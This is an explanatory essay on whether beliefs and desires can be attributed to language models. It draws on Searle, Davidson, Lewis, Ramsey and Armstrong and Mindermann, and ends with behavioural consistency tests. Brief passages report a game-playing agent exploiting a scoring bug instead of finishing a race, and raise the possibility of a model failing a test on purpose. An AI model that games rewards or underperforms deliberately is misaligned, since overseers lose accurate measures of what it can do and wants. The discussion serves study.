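# Attributing beliefs and desires to AI systems with continuous internal states

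## Mode, content and what it means for an internal state to be continuous

A propositional attitude is a mental state in which one takes a stance towards something that can be true or false, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, or fearing that it will. People routinely use such states to explain and predict what others do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so anyone who knows this expects him to stay away.

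Philosophers and computer scientists now dispute whether explanations of this kind also hold for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue a text by training on huge amounts of it. The dispute matters in practice because, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. But the internal states of these systems are long lists of numbers, and nobody has labelled the numbers as beliefs or goals. To decide whether such a list could be a belief, and which belief it would be, we first need to know what having a belief involves.

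### Mode and content

The philosopher John Searle distinguished the mode of a mental state from its content. In *The nature of Intentional states* (1983), the opening chapter of his book *Intentionality*, he begins by observing that many mental states are about something. A belief is a belief that something is the case, and a desire is a desire to do something or for something to happen. Searle called this property Intentionality, with a capital letter to distinguish it from intending to do something, which is only one instance of it. Some mental states, such as nervousness about nothing in particular, lack it.

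For Searle, a state with this property has the form S(r), where S is the psychological mode, or kind of attitude, and r is the representative content, or what the attitude is about. He took the pattern from his earlier work on speech, where an utterance has the form F(p), a force applied to a proposition. In *Intentionality of perception*, Baumgartner and Klawitter pair statements with beliefs, orders with desires, and promises with intentions. The statement "The door is locked" and the order "Lock the door!" concern the same state of affairs but differ in force.

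Beliefs about the same situation can differ in content. A visitor may believe that the front door is locked without believing that the fire exit is locked, even though they are the same door. So naming the object of a belief does not specify its content. Searle also resisted the older view, which Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made standard, that belief is a relation between a person and an abstract object called a proposition. He thought the proposition is the belief's content, not its object. This formulation is convenient for anyone studying a machine, because they no longer have to explain how the machine makes contact with abstract objects. They still have to explain how one of its states comes to have conditions under which it is true.

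Attitudes can also differ in mode while sharing the same content. A woman lying in bed at night might believe or desire that *the front door is locked*. If she believes it, she stays in bed, says yes when her husband asks whether it is locked, and in the morning reaches for the key before she tries the handle. If she wants it to be locked but doubts that it is, she has a reason to get up and lock it. If she intends to lock it, she has stopped deliberating, and the content has changed slightly to *I lock the front door*. If her husband locks it first, her desire is satisfied but her intention is not, because on Searle's account an intention succeeds only if it brings about the action itself.

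Someone in a hallway filling with smoke may fear that the door is locked and so look for a window. Searle tried to break emotions like this down into beliefs and desires. Being sorry that p, for instance, involves believing p and wanting p not to be so, which he wrote as Sorry(p) → Bel(p) & Des(~p). Fear fits the pattern with a weaker belief, that p may be so. Supposition differs from these attitudes. A detective who supposes that the door was locked does nothing about the door. He works out that the burglar must then have used the window, drops the supposition, and keeps the conditional that if the door was locked, the burglar used the window.

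None of this behaviour comes from one attitude alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the usual view is that believing something typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. With the same belief about the door, someone who wants to go out looks for the key, while someone who wants to sleep can go to sleep.

### Direction of fit

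Belief and desire differ most basically in where the mistake lies when their content doesn't match the world. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists, but the man bought margarine. The shopper made a mistake in his shopping, which he can't correct by crossing out "butter" on his list. The detective made a mistake in his record, so he should cross the word out.

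Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction because it is supposed to match how things are, and it should change if it does not. A desire has a world-to-mind direction, and an unfulfilled desire is not an error. Anscombe's two papers may carry the same words in the same ink. One of them is a shopping list because of how the man uses it, which nobody could discover by inspecting the paper alone. A researcher looking at a pattern of numbers inside a network has a similar difficulty in telling whether it is a belief or a desire.

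Direction of fit sorts attitudes into broad groups but doesn't distinguish the attitudes within each group. Wanting and intending both have the world-to-mind direction, while believing and expecting both have the mind-to-world direction. Some attitudes have neither. The philosopher J. David Velleman observed that if someone assumes something purely for the sake of argument, a mismatch with the world is nobody's fault. Hope seems mixed. G. F. Schueler noted that a person who knows today is Sunday cannot hope that tomorrow will not be Monday, so the facts constrain hope even though it is usually classed as world-to-mind. One can reply that the facts constrain only the belief underlying the hope. Either way, showing that a state is goal-like does not show that it is a desire, still less an intention.

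### Degrees, and the difference between having a belief and using it

Attitudes also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Credences are often defined in terms of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. That person has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Utility is the corresponding measure for desire.

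Credence and strength of desire together determine what she should do. Suppose that, for the woman in bed, a night with the door unlocked would be 100 times as bad as getting up to check. If getting up has a disutility of 1 and her credence that the door is locked is *c*, staying in bed has an expected disutility of 100 × (1 − *c*). At a credence of 0.95 this is 5, so she should get up. At 0.995 it is 0.5, so she should go to sleep. Multiplying both disutilities by ten would not change either decision. This is why, as Chalmers remarks, there is no obvious absolute scale for desire, and utilities may reduce to preferences between outcomes.

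Lotteries are a problem for the view that belief is just high credence. A person with one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still not quite believe that it will, yet she may believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

Most of a person's beliefs are not in use at any given moment. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it is stored and ready for use. An attitude is occurrent when it is active now, guiding reasoning or action. The same distinction applies to desires. Someone can want for months to propose to a partner and think about it only now and then.

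Content also differs from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries it, as ink carries a message. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different vehicles with the same content. A vehicle and its content need not share features. The words "a red door" need not be red, and a quantity that varies smoothly can carry a yes or no. So the fact that a neural network's states are continuous does not by itself show that they cannot be beliefs that something is so.

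### Two conceptions of a proposition

Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and the disagreement affects what anyone should look for inside a machine.

On one view, a proposition is a structure made of parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) uses the example "Jason loves Patty", which on this view expresses a complex of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, arranged as [j[L[p]]]. Swapping Jason and Patty gives a different proposition with the same parts. Chalmers describes a version in which the parts are concepts.

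The rival view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a way things could be. Suppose there are only two facts, whether the door is locked and whether the light is on. There are then four possible worlds. The proposition that the door is locked is the set of the two worlds in which it is locked. The proposition that the door is locked and the light is on is the overlap of two such sets, which contains one world. The negation of a proposition is the set of all the other worlds. On this view, believing a proposition rules out the worlds in which it is false, and learning shrinks the set of worlds that remain.

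This second view is simple but has a well-known problem. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, and there is only one set of all worlds, so all necessary truths become a single proposition. Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore believe that there is no greatest natural number, along with every theorem not yet proved. Structured propositions avoid this problem because the two claims have different parts. However, the possible-worlds view handles half-formed beliefs more easily. Robert Stalnaker, who defends it, borrows the case of a small child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what a doctor is, and who comes to understand it over years. It is hard to say on which day the child acquired a structure containing the concept *doctor*, but we can easily describe the child as able to exclude more and more of the possibilities in which Daddy is something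 else. The case is relevant to neural networks because they also learn by small steps.

If contents have parts, it is natural to expect a vehicle to have reusable parts too, such as one for the door and one for being locked, with some way of joining them that distinguishes "Jason loves Patty" from "Patty loves Jason". But this doesn't follow logically. One could imagine a creature whose internal state when P holds has nothing in common with its state when P and Q both hold, although the proposition *P and Q* contains *P*. The main reason for doubting that minds work like that is that people who can think that Jason loves Patty can generally also think that Patty loves Jason.

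If content is a set of possible worlds, the vehicle only has to separate the possibilities it admits from those it excludes, and a map can do that as well as a sentence. Chalmers wants to count map-like states too, as "generalized propositional attitudes", because a mouse's inner map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it resembles a sentence.

### How a language model computes

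A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The initial vector for "key" is the same whether the text is about locks or music. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "She turned the key, and now the door is", the vector for "key" comes to reflect the earlier word "turned", which suggests a lock rather than music. Artificial neurons then process the result. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , and applies a simple function to it. An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network has computed at a given layer for a given input.

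The model turns its final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. "Locked" might receive 0.6 and "open" 0.2. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

The multipliers *w* are the weights. Training sets them through many small changes that lead the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A second round of training turns the model into a usable assistant. When people use the model, the weights normally stay fixed, and the activations are computed anew for each input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding from this history that predicting tokens is all such a system does. The training goal explains how the weights came about but does not describe what they now compute.

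A model's output probabilities are assigned to tokens, so although they look like credences, they are not, or at least not straightforwardly. When a model is continuing a ghost story, "open" may be the most likely next word after "the door is", but this has no bearing on whether the model takes any door to be open. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that nobody has a good way to get from the probability of a string of symbols to a credence in what the string means.

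Chalmers proposes that a network's occurrent attitudes, if it has any, would be in its activations, and its dispositional attitudes in its weights. The belief that Paris is the capital of France, for example, would be stored in the weights and become active when a question about France comes in. This mapping is less neat for information a model picks up in conversation. If a user mentions that her door is locked, the weights do not change. The information persists only because the sentence remains in the text that the model processes at each step.

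### Three properties that go by the name "continuous"

People who call the states of a neural network continuous may mean any of three things. (They seldom mean that the states last without interruption, which is a separate matter.)

Calling the states "continuous" may mean that they take real-number values. A unit in the network can have an activation of 0.31 or 0.32, whereas a symbol in an ordinary program is either present or absent. Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so the values change in very small steps, but this doesn't matter here.

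They may instead mean that each representation in the network is distributed over many units, each of which also takes part in many other representations. Millière and Buckner contrast this with classical symbolic systems, which operate on discrete symbols with an explicit structure.

Or they may mean that no part of the system corresponds to a single proposition, so one could not add, remove or activate the belief that the door is locked while leaving the rest alone. States that can be added, removed or activated individually are functionally discrete.

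Internal states that take real-number values can still have propositional parts, as a thermostat shows. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends smoothly with the temperature, and a dial sets the temperature at which the heating comes on. Both take continuous values. Yet Chalmers finds it plausible that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. In this device the two have separate vehicles, the strip and the dial, and turning the dial does not bend the strip. Similarly, a person's credence of 0.95 is a real number attached to one definite proposition.

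An internal state can also keep its distinct parts when they are distributed across units. Suppose a two-unit network tracks how strongly the evidence favours two propositions, *the door is locked* (strength *a*) and *the light is on* (strength *b*). The first unit holds *a* + *b* and the second holds *a* − *b*. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the units hold 1.1 and 0.7. Changing either strength alone changes both values, so neither unit represents only the door. But half the sum of the values gives 0.9, and half their difference gives 0.2. If *b* rises to 0.5, the units hold 1.4 and 0.4, and half the sum is still 0.9. Each strength can therefore change without the other, even though both units carry information about both. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the two strengths separately.

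The parts of a map stand for things such as a mountain, a river and an oasis, not for propositions. Moving the mountain north on the map also changes its distance from the coast and its direction to the oasis. In a list of sentences, someone can change "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" and leave every other line as it was, including lines that are now inconsistent with it. No piece of the map is the belief about the distance to the coast, so nobody can delete that belief and keep the others. This feature doesn't depend on continuous values. A map made of black and white squares has it too, and so could a network whose units are only ever on or off.

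The threat to attributing beliefs comes from the absence of propositional parts. "She went for the key because she believed the door was locked" singles out one belief among thousands as the cause of her action. If her beliefs have separate vehicles, as in Jerry Fodor's picture of sentences stored in a "belief box", the explanation can refer to one of them. If everything she believes is held in one state that acts as a whole, it is less clear what singling out that belief could mean. This is a serious problem if beliefs are separate inner causes, but not if they are patterns in behaviour. It is not yet known whether language models lack propositional parts, because their real-number values and distributed representations are compatible with either answer.

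Suppose a researcher has picked out a pattern of activation that appears when a model reads about the woman and her key. The pattern might be about the door, only the word "locked", or the sort of story in which doors get locked. Even once its content is settled, the model might take that content to be true, be working towards making it true, or be supposing it for a user who is writing a crime novel. We therefore need to explain both what fixes the state's content and what fixes its mode.

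## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

People usually work out what others believe and want from what they say and do. It helps that they share a language with the other person and know roughly what people care about. In papers from 1973 and 1974, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how far an interpreter could get without that help. His interpreter meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and has to work out from scratch what she means and believes. Davidson called this radical interpretation.

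A language model writes in our language, so nobody has to decipher it. But anyone who attributes beliefs and desires to it cannot assume that it resembles a person, and has to ask which beliefs and desires the evidence supports without that assumption.

### Davidson's interpreter

If a speaker assents to a sentence whenever it rains, we would naturally guess that the sentence means "It is raining". But suppose she assents to it one day in dry weather. Either the guess was wrong or she is mistaken about the weather, and her assent fits both explanations. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, traces this difficulty to W. V. Quine, who saw that a translator can adjust hypotheses about a speaker's beliefs to defend rival hypotheses about what she means.

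Quine and Davidson both answered with a principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs largely agree with his own. With beliefs held roughly fixed, he can work out what the speaker's words mean. Quine's translator credits the speaker with the beliefs he imagines he would have in her place, but he may drop this assumption if a different translation is strikingly simpler. Davidson thought an interpreter could not do without the assumption.

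From 1978 Davidson tried to infer desires as well. As evidence, he now used which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. He thought an observer could detect this preference without understanding either sentence. The interpreter first finds the speaker's logical words, such as "not" and "or", then uses decision theory to calculate her credence and utility for each sentence, and finally uses charity to work out what the sentences mean. For example, if her credence in one sentence goes up whenever she accepts another, the first might mean "It is raining" and the second "There is a patter on the roof".

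Even identifying a speaker's logical words turned out to be hard. In 1979 Davidson proposed that a connective means "one or the other but not both" if the speaker always ranks the compound sentence between its two parts. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that a perfectly rational speaker can fail this test. In Rabinowicz's example, C, D and E are equally likely, exactly one of them will happen, and they are worth 0, 2 and 3. "C or D" is then worth 1 on average and "C or E" is worth 1.5. If just one of those two sentences is true, C has not happened, so the compound is worth the average of D and E, which is 2.5, more than either part. Davidson switched to looking for "not both". Rabinowicz objects that the theorem used to calculate credences and utilities requires more propositions than any language has sentences, so the method could work only approximately, and that nobody had shown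 that it does.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed the interpreter far more evidence. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each particle in his body is doing, what has happened to him and what he would do in other circumstances. He then asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. He was not proposing a way to study people, since nobody could collect such evidence.

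He answered that Karl's attitudes and meanings must fit the physical facts and one another in the ways a person's do, according to common sense. He listed six constraints, and allowed that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. This rules out an interpretation on which Karl, standing in a downpour with normal eyesight, believes that the sun is shining, but it still allows him to make mistakes. If Karl has just looked at a clock that stopped at noon, charity favours attributing to him the false belief that it is noon. Lewis's refined version requires that a single method of learning from evidence would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. It also requires that a single set of basic values would produce both our desires and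 Karl's, given what each of us believes.

Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, he performs the available act with the highest expected utility. So if Karl raises his arm as a taxi approaches, we cannot say that he wants to walk home and believes that raising his arm will stop the taxi, unless he has another reason to raise it.

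The other constraints mainly concern language. Suppose we translate Karl's cry "Ionlay!" as saying that a lion is present. By the Principle of Truthfulness, he should then want to avoid shouting it unless there is a lion, and should come to believe there is one when he hears it from others. This rules out translations on which Karl and his neighbours routinely tell each other things they believe are false. Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules for the meanings of sentences, so we cannot assign each sentence a meaning unrelated to its words. By the Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he could be brought to say, so we cannot attribute to him a secret set of beliefs that he has no reason to hide. The Triangle Principle rules out saying that Karl believes snow is white if he rejects the sentence in his own language that means snow is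 white.

Lewis preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires from their life history and all their behaviour before working out what their words mean. He thought the approach he drew from Davidson relied too heavily on speech. An interpreter of a chatbot has to rely mostly on speech, since producing text is nearly all a chatbot does. An AI agent that also edits files or spends money provides more of the non-verbal evidence Lewis wanted.

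Lewis accepted that for some people, such as a compulsive thief with confused desires, no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, and that several compromises might then be equally good. But if someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl's beliefs and desires both satisfied every constraint, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. The Rationalization Principle certainly has to be combined with the other constraints, because on its own it allows many interpretations of the same choices.

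### One choice, two explanations

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Let *p*(*s*) be her credence that the world is in state *s*, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be her utility from doing *a* in that state. The expected utility of *a* is the sum of *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) over all states, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

| | Credence in rain | Take it: rain / dry | Leave it: rain / dry | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
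|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 / −1 | −3 / 0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 / −1.75 | −1.5 / 0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

She takes the umbrella on both interpretations. On the first, she thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. On the second, she expects rain and minds getting wet less, but greatly dislikes carrying an umbrella for nothing.

Anyone can construct such a rival. Choose a different credence function *q* that is nonzero wherever *p* is, and multiply each utility by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). When we calculate expected utility again, the *q*(*s*) cancels:

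Σ *q*(*s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*)

Every act keeps exactly the expected utility it had before, so the ranking of acts stays the same however many acts we add.

Her response to new evidence doesn't distinguish the two interpretations either. Suppose she sees a patch of blue sky, which is three times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. On the first interpretation, her credence in rain falls from 0.3 to 0.125, so taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of −0.875 and leaving it −0.375. On the second, her credence falls from 0.6 to one third, and the expected utilities are about −1.17 and −0.5. Both interpretations predict that she will now leave the umbrella at home. Updating by Bayes' rule changes *p* and *q* in step, so the new expected utilities on the two interpretations differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3.

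Asking her how likely rain is gives us evidence of her credence only if we know what her words mean and assume that she wants to tell us the truth, which is an assumption about her desires.

### Attempts to separate belief from desire

Frank Ramsey proposed a solution in 1926. He looked for what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference by itself to how much the person values any outcome. For most people, the proposition that a tossed coin lands heads is like this. Suppose the woman prefers a concert ticket to a book, but doesn't care whether she gets the ticket on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. If her credence in heads is *x*, and the prizes have utilities *t* and *b*, then

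*xt* + (1 − *x*)*b* = *xb* + (1 − *x*)*t*

so (2*x* − 1)(*t* − *b*) = 0. Since *t* and *b* differ, *x* must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out this step in general form.

Once Ramsey had a proposition with credence 0.5, he could use it to measure desire. If the book has a utility of 0 and the ticket 1, and she is indifferent between a dinner and the coin gamble, the dinner has a utility of 0.5. Further gambles fill in the rest of the scale. He could then measure her credence in any other proposition. If she is indifferent between a prize with a utility of 0.3 and a gamble that yields an outcome with a utility of 1 if it rains and one with a utility of 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.3.

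The method fails if the coin is not neutral for her. Suppose she has a superstitious fondness for heads, which makes both prizes worth twice as much to her when the coin lands that way. She would then be indifferent between the two gambles if her credence in heads were one third. An observer could check for this fondness by letting her place the coin and seeing whether she cares which side faces up. She cannot set the weather, however, and to measure her credence in rain Ramsey had to include the weather in the outcomes she compares, so he was relying on hypothetical choices. Davidson objected that offering someone a gamble means describing it to her, and a radical interpreter does not yet know her language. Other philosophers have questioned the notion of ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of Ramsey's theory that does not use it.

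Another approach is to assume that prizes are worth the same whatever the state of the world, so that a dollar is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather. This excludes the second interpretation of the umbrella, which rescales her values so that everything is worth half as much in rain and 1.75 times as much in dry weather. The assumption seems fair for small sums and ordinary weather, but it is a bad one for fire insurance. If a homeowner pays $200 for a policy that pays out $100,000 if her house burns down, and a dollar is always worth the same to her, her credence in a fire must be at least 1 in 500. But she may well think the chance is 1 in 1,000 and need the money three times as badly after a fire.

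Experimenters often avoid the problem by setting the payoffs themselves. If we already know that the utilities in the first row of the table are right, her taking the umbrella shows that her credence in rain is at least 0.25, and we can narrow this down by varying the payoffs. A scoring rule can elicit her credence in one step. We ask her for a probability of rain, *r*, and penalise her by (1 − *r*)² if it rains and by *r*² if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is lowest when *r* equals her credence. But this works only if the penalties matter to her equally in both kinds of weather. If her credence were 0.6 and the penalties mattered 3.5 times as much to her in dry weather as in rain, she would report 0.3.

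A more basic doubt is whether a language model cares about the payoffs at all, since writing "you will lose ten points" in a prompt does not give it a desire to keep its points. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a January 2026 blog post by Jessica, makes fun of the debate over which words researchers may use for such systems. The speaker in the post wants to infer a model's utilities from its decisions and the beliefs it reports. When a listener suggests putting a scoring rule in the prompt, the speaker admits that the model might not react to it, because it doesn't experience rewards as a person does.

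The principle of charity works better in the umbrella case. If the woman has seen the same forecast as us, a 30 per cent chance of rain, then in her place we would have a credence of 0.3 in rain. The second interpretation also implies that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worse for her than getting soaked, which few people would agree with. The first interpretation is therefore more charitable on both counts, but only because we expect her to learn from forecasts and dislike getting wet as we do.

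### Preferences and mistakes

So far the woman has been perfectly rational. Real people forget things and plan badly, so an observer who wants to know what they desire also has to work out which of their actions were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that finding the simplest overall account of a person's behaviour would not identify those mistakes.

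Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which is what the agent wants, and a planner *g*, which turns *R* into behaviour. All the agent's false beliefs, biases and lapses belong to the planner. The agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation of behaviour could not help. The observer's task is to find a planner and a reward function for which *g*(*R*) = π.

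Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one can always invent a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella under dark clouds and leaves it at home under a clear sky. The sensible interpretation is that she wants to stay dry without carrying things needlessly, and plans fairly well. But she might want nothing and simply have these habits. She might want to do exactly what she does in each situation for its own sake, and be perfectly rational about it. Or she might want to get wet and to carry an umbrella under a clear sky, and always choose the worst way to get what she wants.

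These alternatives are simple, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any program for a correct pair can be used to compute the woman's policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into "she wants nothing and does this" or "she wants to do just this". So these empty interpretations are nearly as short as any interpretation can be. To get the perverse one, a programmer adds a minus sign to the reward in the sensible pair and another to the planner. The two cancel out, and the program is hardly any longer.

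The sensible interpretation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the person's mistakes exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences and errors would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible interpretation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They prove the rest of the argument for any programming language in which the few operations involved, such as changing a sign, are short. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not remove the problem.

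A machine that relied on the perverse interpretation to help the woman would do the opposite of what she wants. Yet people understand each other's preferences well enough to avoid such errors, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. For example, if a man drops his dinner on the floor and swears, everyone assumes he wanted to eat it. This explains well how people understand each other, and it resembles Lewis's principle of charity. But it does not refute the result, because the shared assumptions add information that simplicity could not supply.

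Looking inside the agent may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only an unlikely four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his manner that he will. The two desires are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same act. If we could read Alice's program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

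This is an advantage of Lewis's broader evidence over Davidson's, and researchers have much of that evidence for AI systems. Chalmers calls the corresponding project computational interpretation, which solves for a system's attitudes from its algorithm, its internal states and relevant facts about its environment. Still, Alice's program is easy to read only because its variables have labels such as "cards" and "behaviour". In a neural network, a researcher would first have to work out what the numbers represent.

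### Which assumptions carry over to an AI system

How competent an AI system seems depends on which desire an observer assumes it has. One system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course. Instead, it exploited a bug to get a high score by crashing round in circles. It would seem a hopeless player to someone who assumed it was trying to finish the race, but a good one to someone who assumed it was after points. The programmers had better evidence of its desire, because they knew they had rewarded it for points. Even this would not prove that the system wanted points, since a trained system's goal can differ from the one it was trained on.

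The assumptions about desire are the hardest to carry over. We expect a stranger to avoid pain and want company because she has a body and a history much like ours, which a language model lacks. Assuming that a chatbot wants to be helpful because its developers trained it to behave helpfully is often circular, since we are trying to find out whether the training gave it that goal or only the behaviour.

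Charity about belief is easier to justify. Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs to fit the evidence Karl had encountered, and a developer can keep a record of the text a model learned from. Much of that text comes from people describing the world as they believe it to be, so tracking ordinary facts, such as which city is the capital of France, can help a model predict it. However, the text also contains novels, lies and outdated news, and we cannot assume that the model sorts them as a human reader would. Nor can we assume that the model is truthful in Lewis's sense, because it may only be continuing a piece of fiction.

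Assumptions about error need particular care with AI systems. When a tired student gets an easy sum wrong, we put it down to tiredness because we know how people fail. AI systems can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, so we can infer less from a wrong answer. A model that fails a test may be unable to pass it, or it may be able to pass but be trying to fail. As with the sensible and perverse accounts of the woman with the umbrella, both explanations fit the behaviour, so a single failure cannot decide between them.

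Comparing a system with others like it might help in interpreting it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted stating his original problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. If Karl does something odd, it matters what other people in the same state typically do. It is unclear what the comparison group for a language model is. It might be copies with the same weights, other models with a similar design, or the people whose writing the model learned from, and each choice could support a different interpretation.

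An interpreter can test whether the system is consistent without first assuming that it resembles a person. If it prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the same options are worded differently, and its choices should fit the probabilities it reports. Consistency would not show which interpretation is correct, because the two accounts of the woman with the umbrella are equally consistent. But if small changes in wording kept reversing the system's choices, we would have little reason to attribute to it a stable preference between those outcomes.

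## What behavioural tests show about language models

Researchers can check a language model for consistency by asking it about the same matter in many ways. If a model puts a patient's chance of having kidney disease at 30 per cent, it should recommend screening to a doctor who screens anyone with a risk above 10 per cent. It should also accept a bet on the disease at four to one and decline one at even money. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for each patient could predict all of a model's answers to questions like these.

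### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model receives a patient's age, weight, habits and medical history, and predicts whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it receives part of a game of Werewolf, in which players argue about which of them are secretly werewolves, and predicts whether a particular player is one. In the scientific cases, it receives the materials of a survey experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

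The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, once as a number from 0 to 1, once on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as one of five ranges. The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, while the other 12 gave four rules, each worded in three ways. For example, one prompt said to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. Another offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third said that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 9*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.1, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

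Smolin and Wilder suppose that a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers to a case, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. They assume that *z* is the only thing linking the answers, so once we know *z*, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict another.

This would be an empty hypothesis if *z* could be linked to the answers in any way at all. We can write a row of yes-or-no answers as a decimal such as 0.1011, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. That decimal is a single number, and anyone who knew the code could read every answer off it, however incoherent the answers were. To rule this out, Smolin and Wilder require that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. For each decision prompt *j*,

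logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The numbers *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. If *α* is 4.4 and *β* is 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.1. It says yes about 84 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2, and about 18 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.05. A larger *β* would make the switch sharper.

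Smolin and Wilder link the model's numerical report of the probability to *z* differently. They assume that the report follows a beta distribution, Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*), with mean *z*. This puts *z* on the probability scale, and *φ* determines how closely the reports cluster around it.

After fitting these links on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models tended to score lower. Weak models said yes somewhat more often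 as *z* rose, whereas strong ones came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*.

A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question the observer has never seen the model answer. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate links with a shared one,

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

where *τ* is the cut-off that the prompt's instructions imply. They fitted *α* and *β* on two of the three ways of stating the rule and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed both at once. For the strongest models, the predictions still ordered the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Weaker models became much harder to predict. This is good evidence of coherence in the strong models, because a predictor that had merely learned their habits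 with kidney patients would be of no use for Werewolf.

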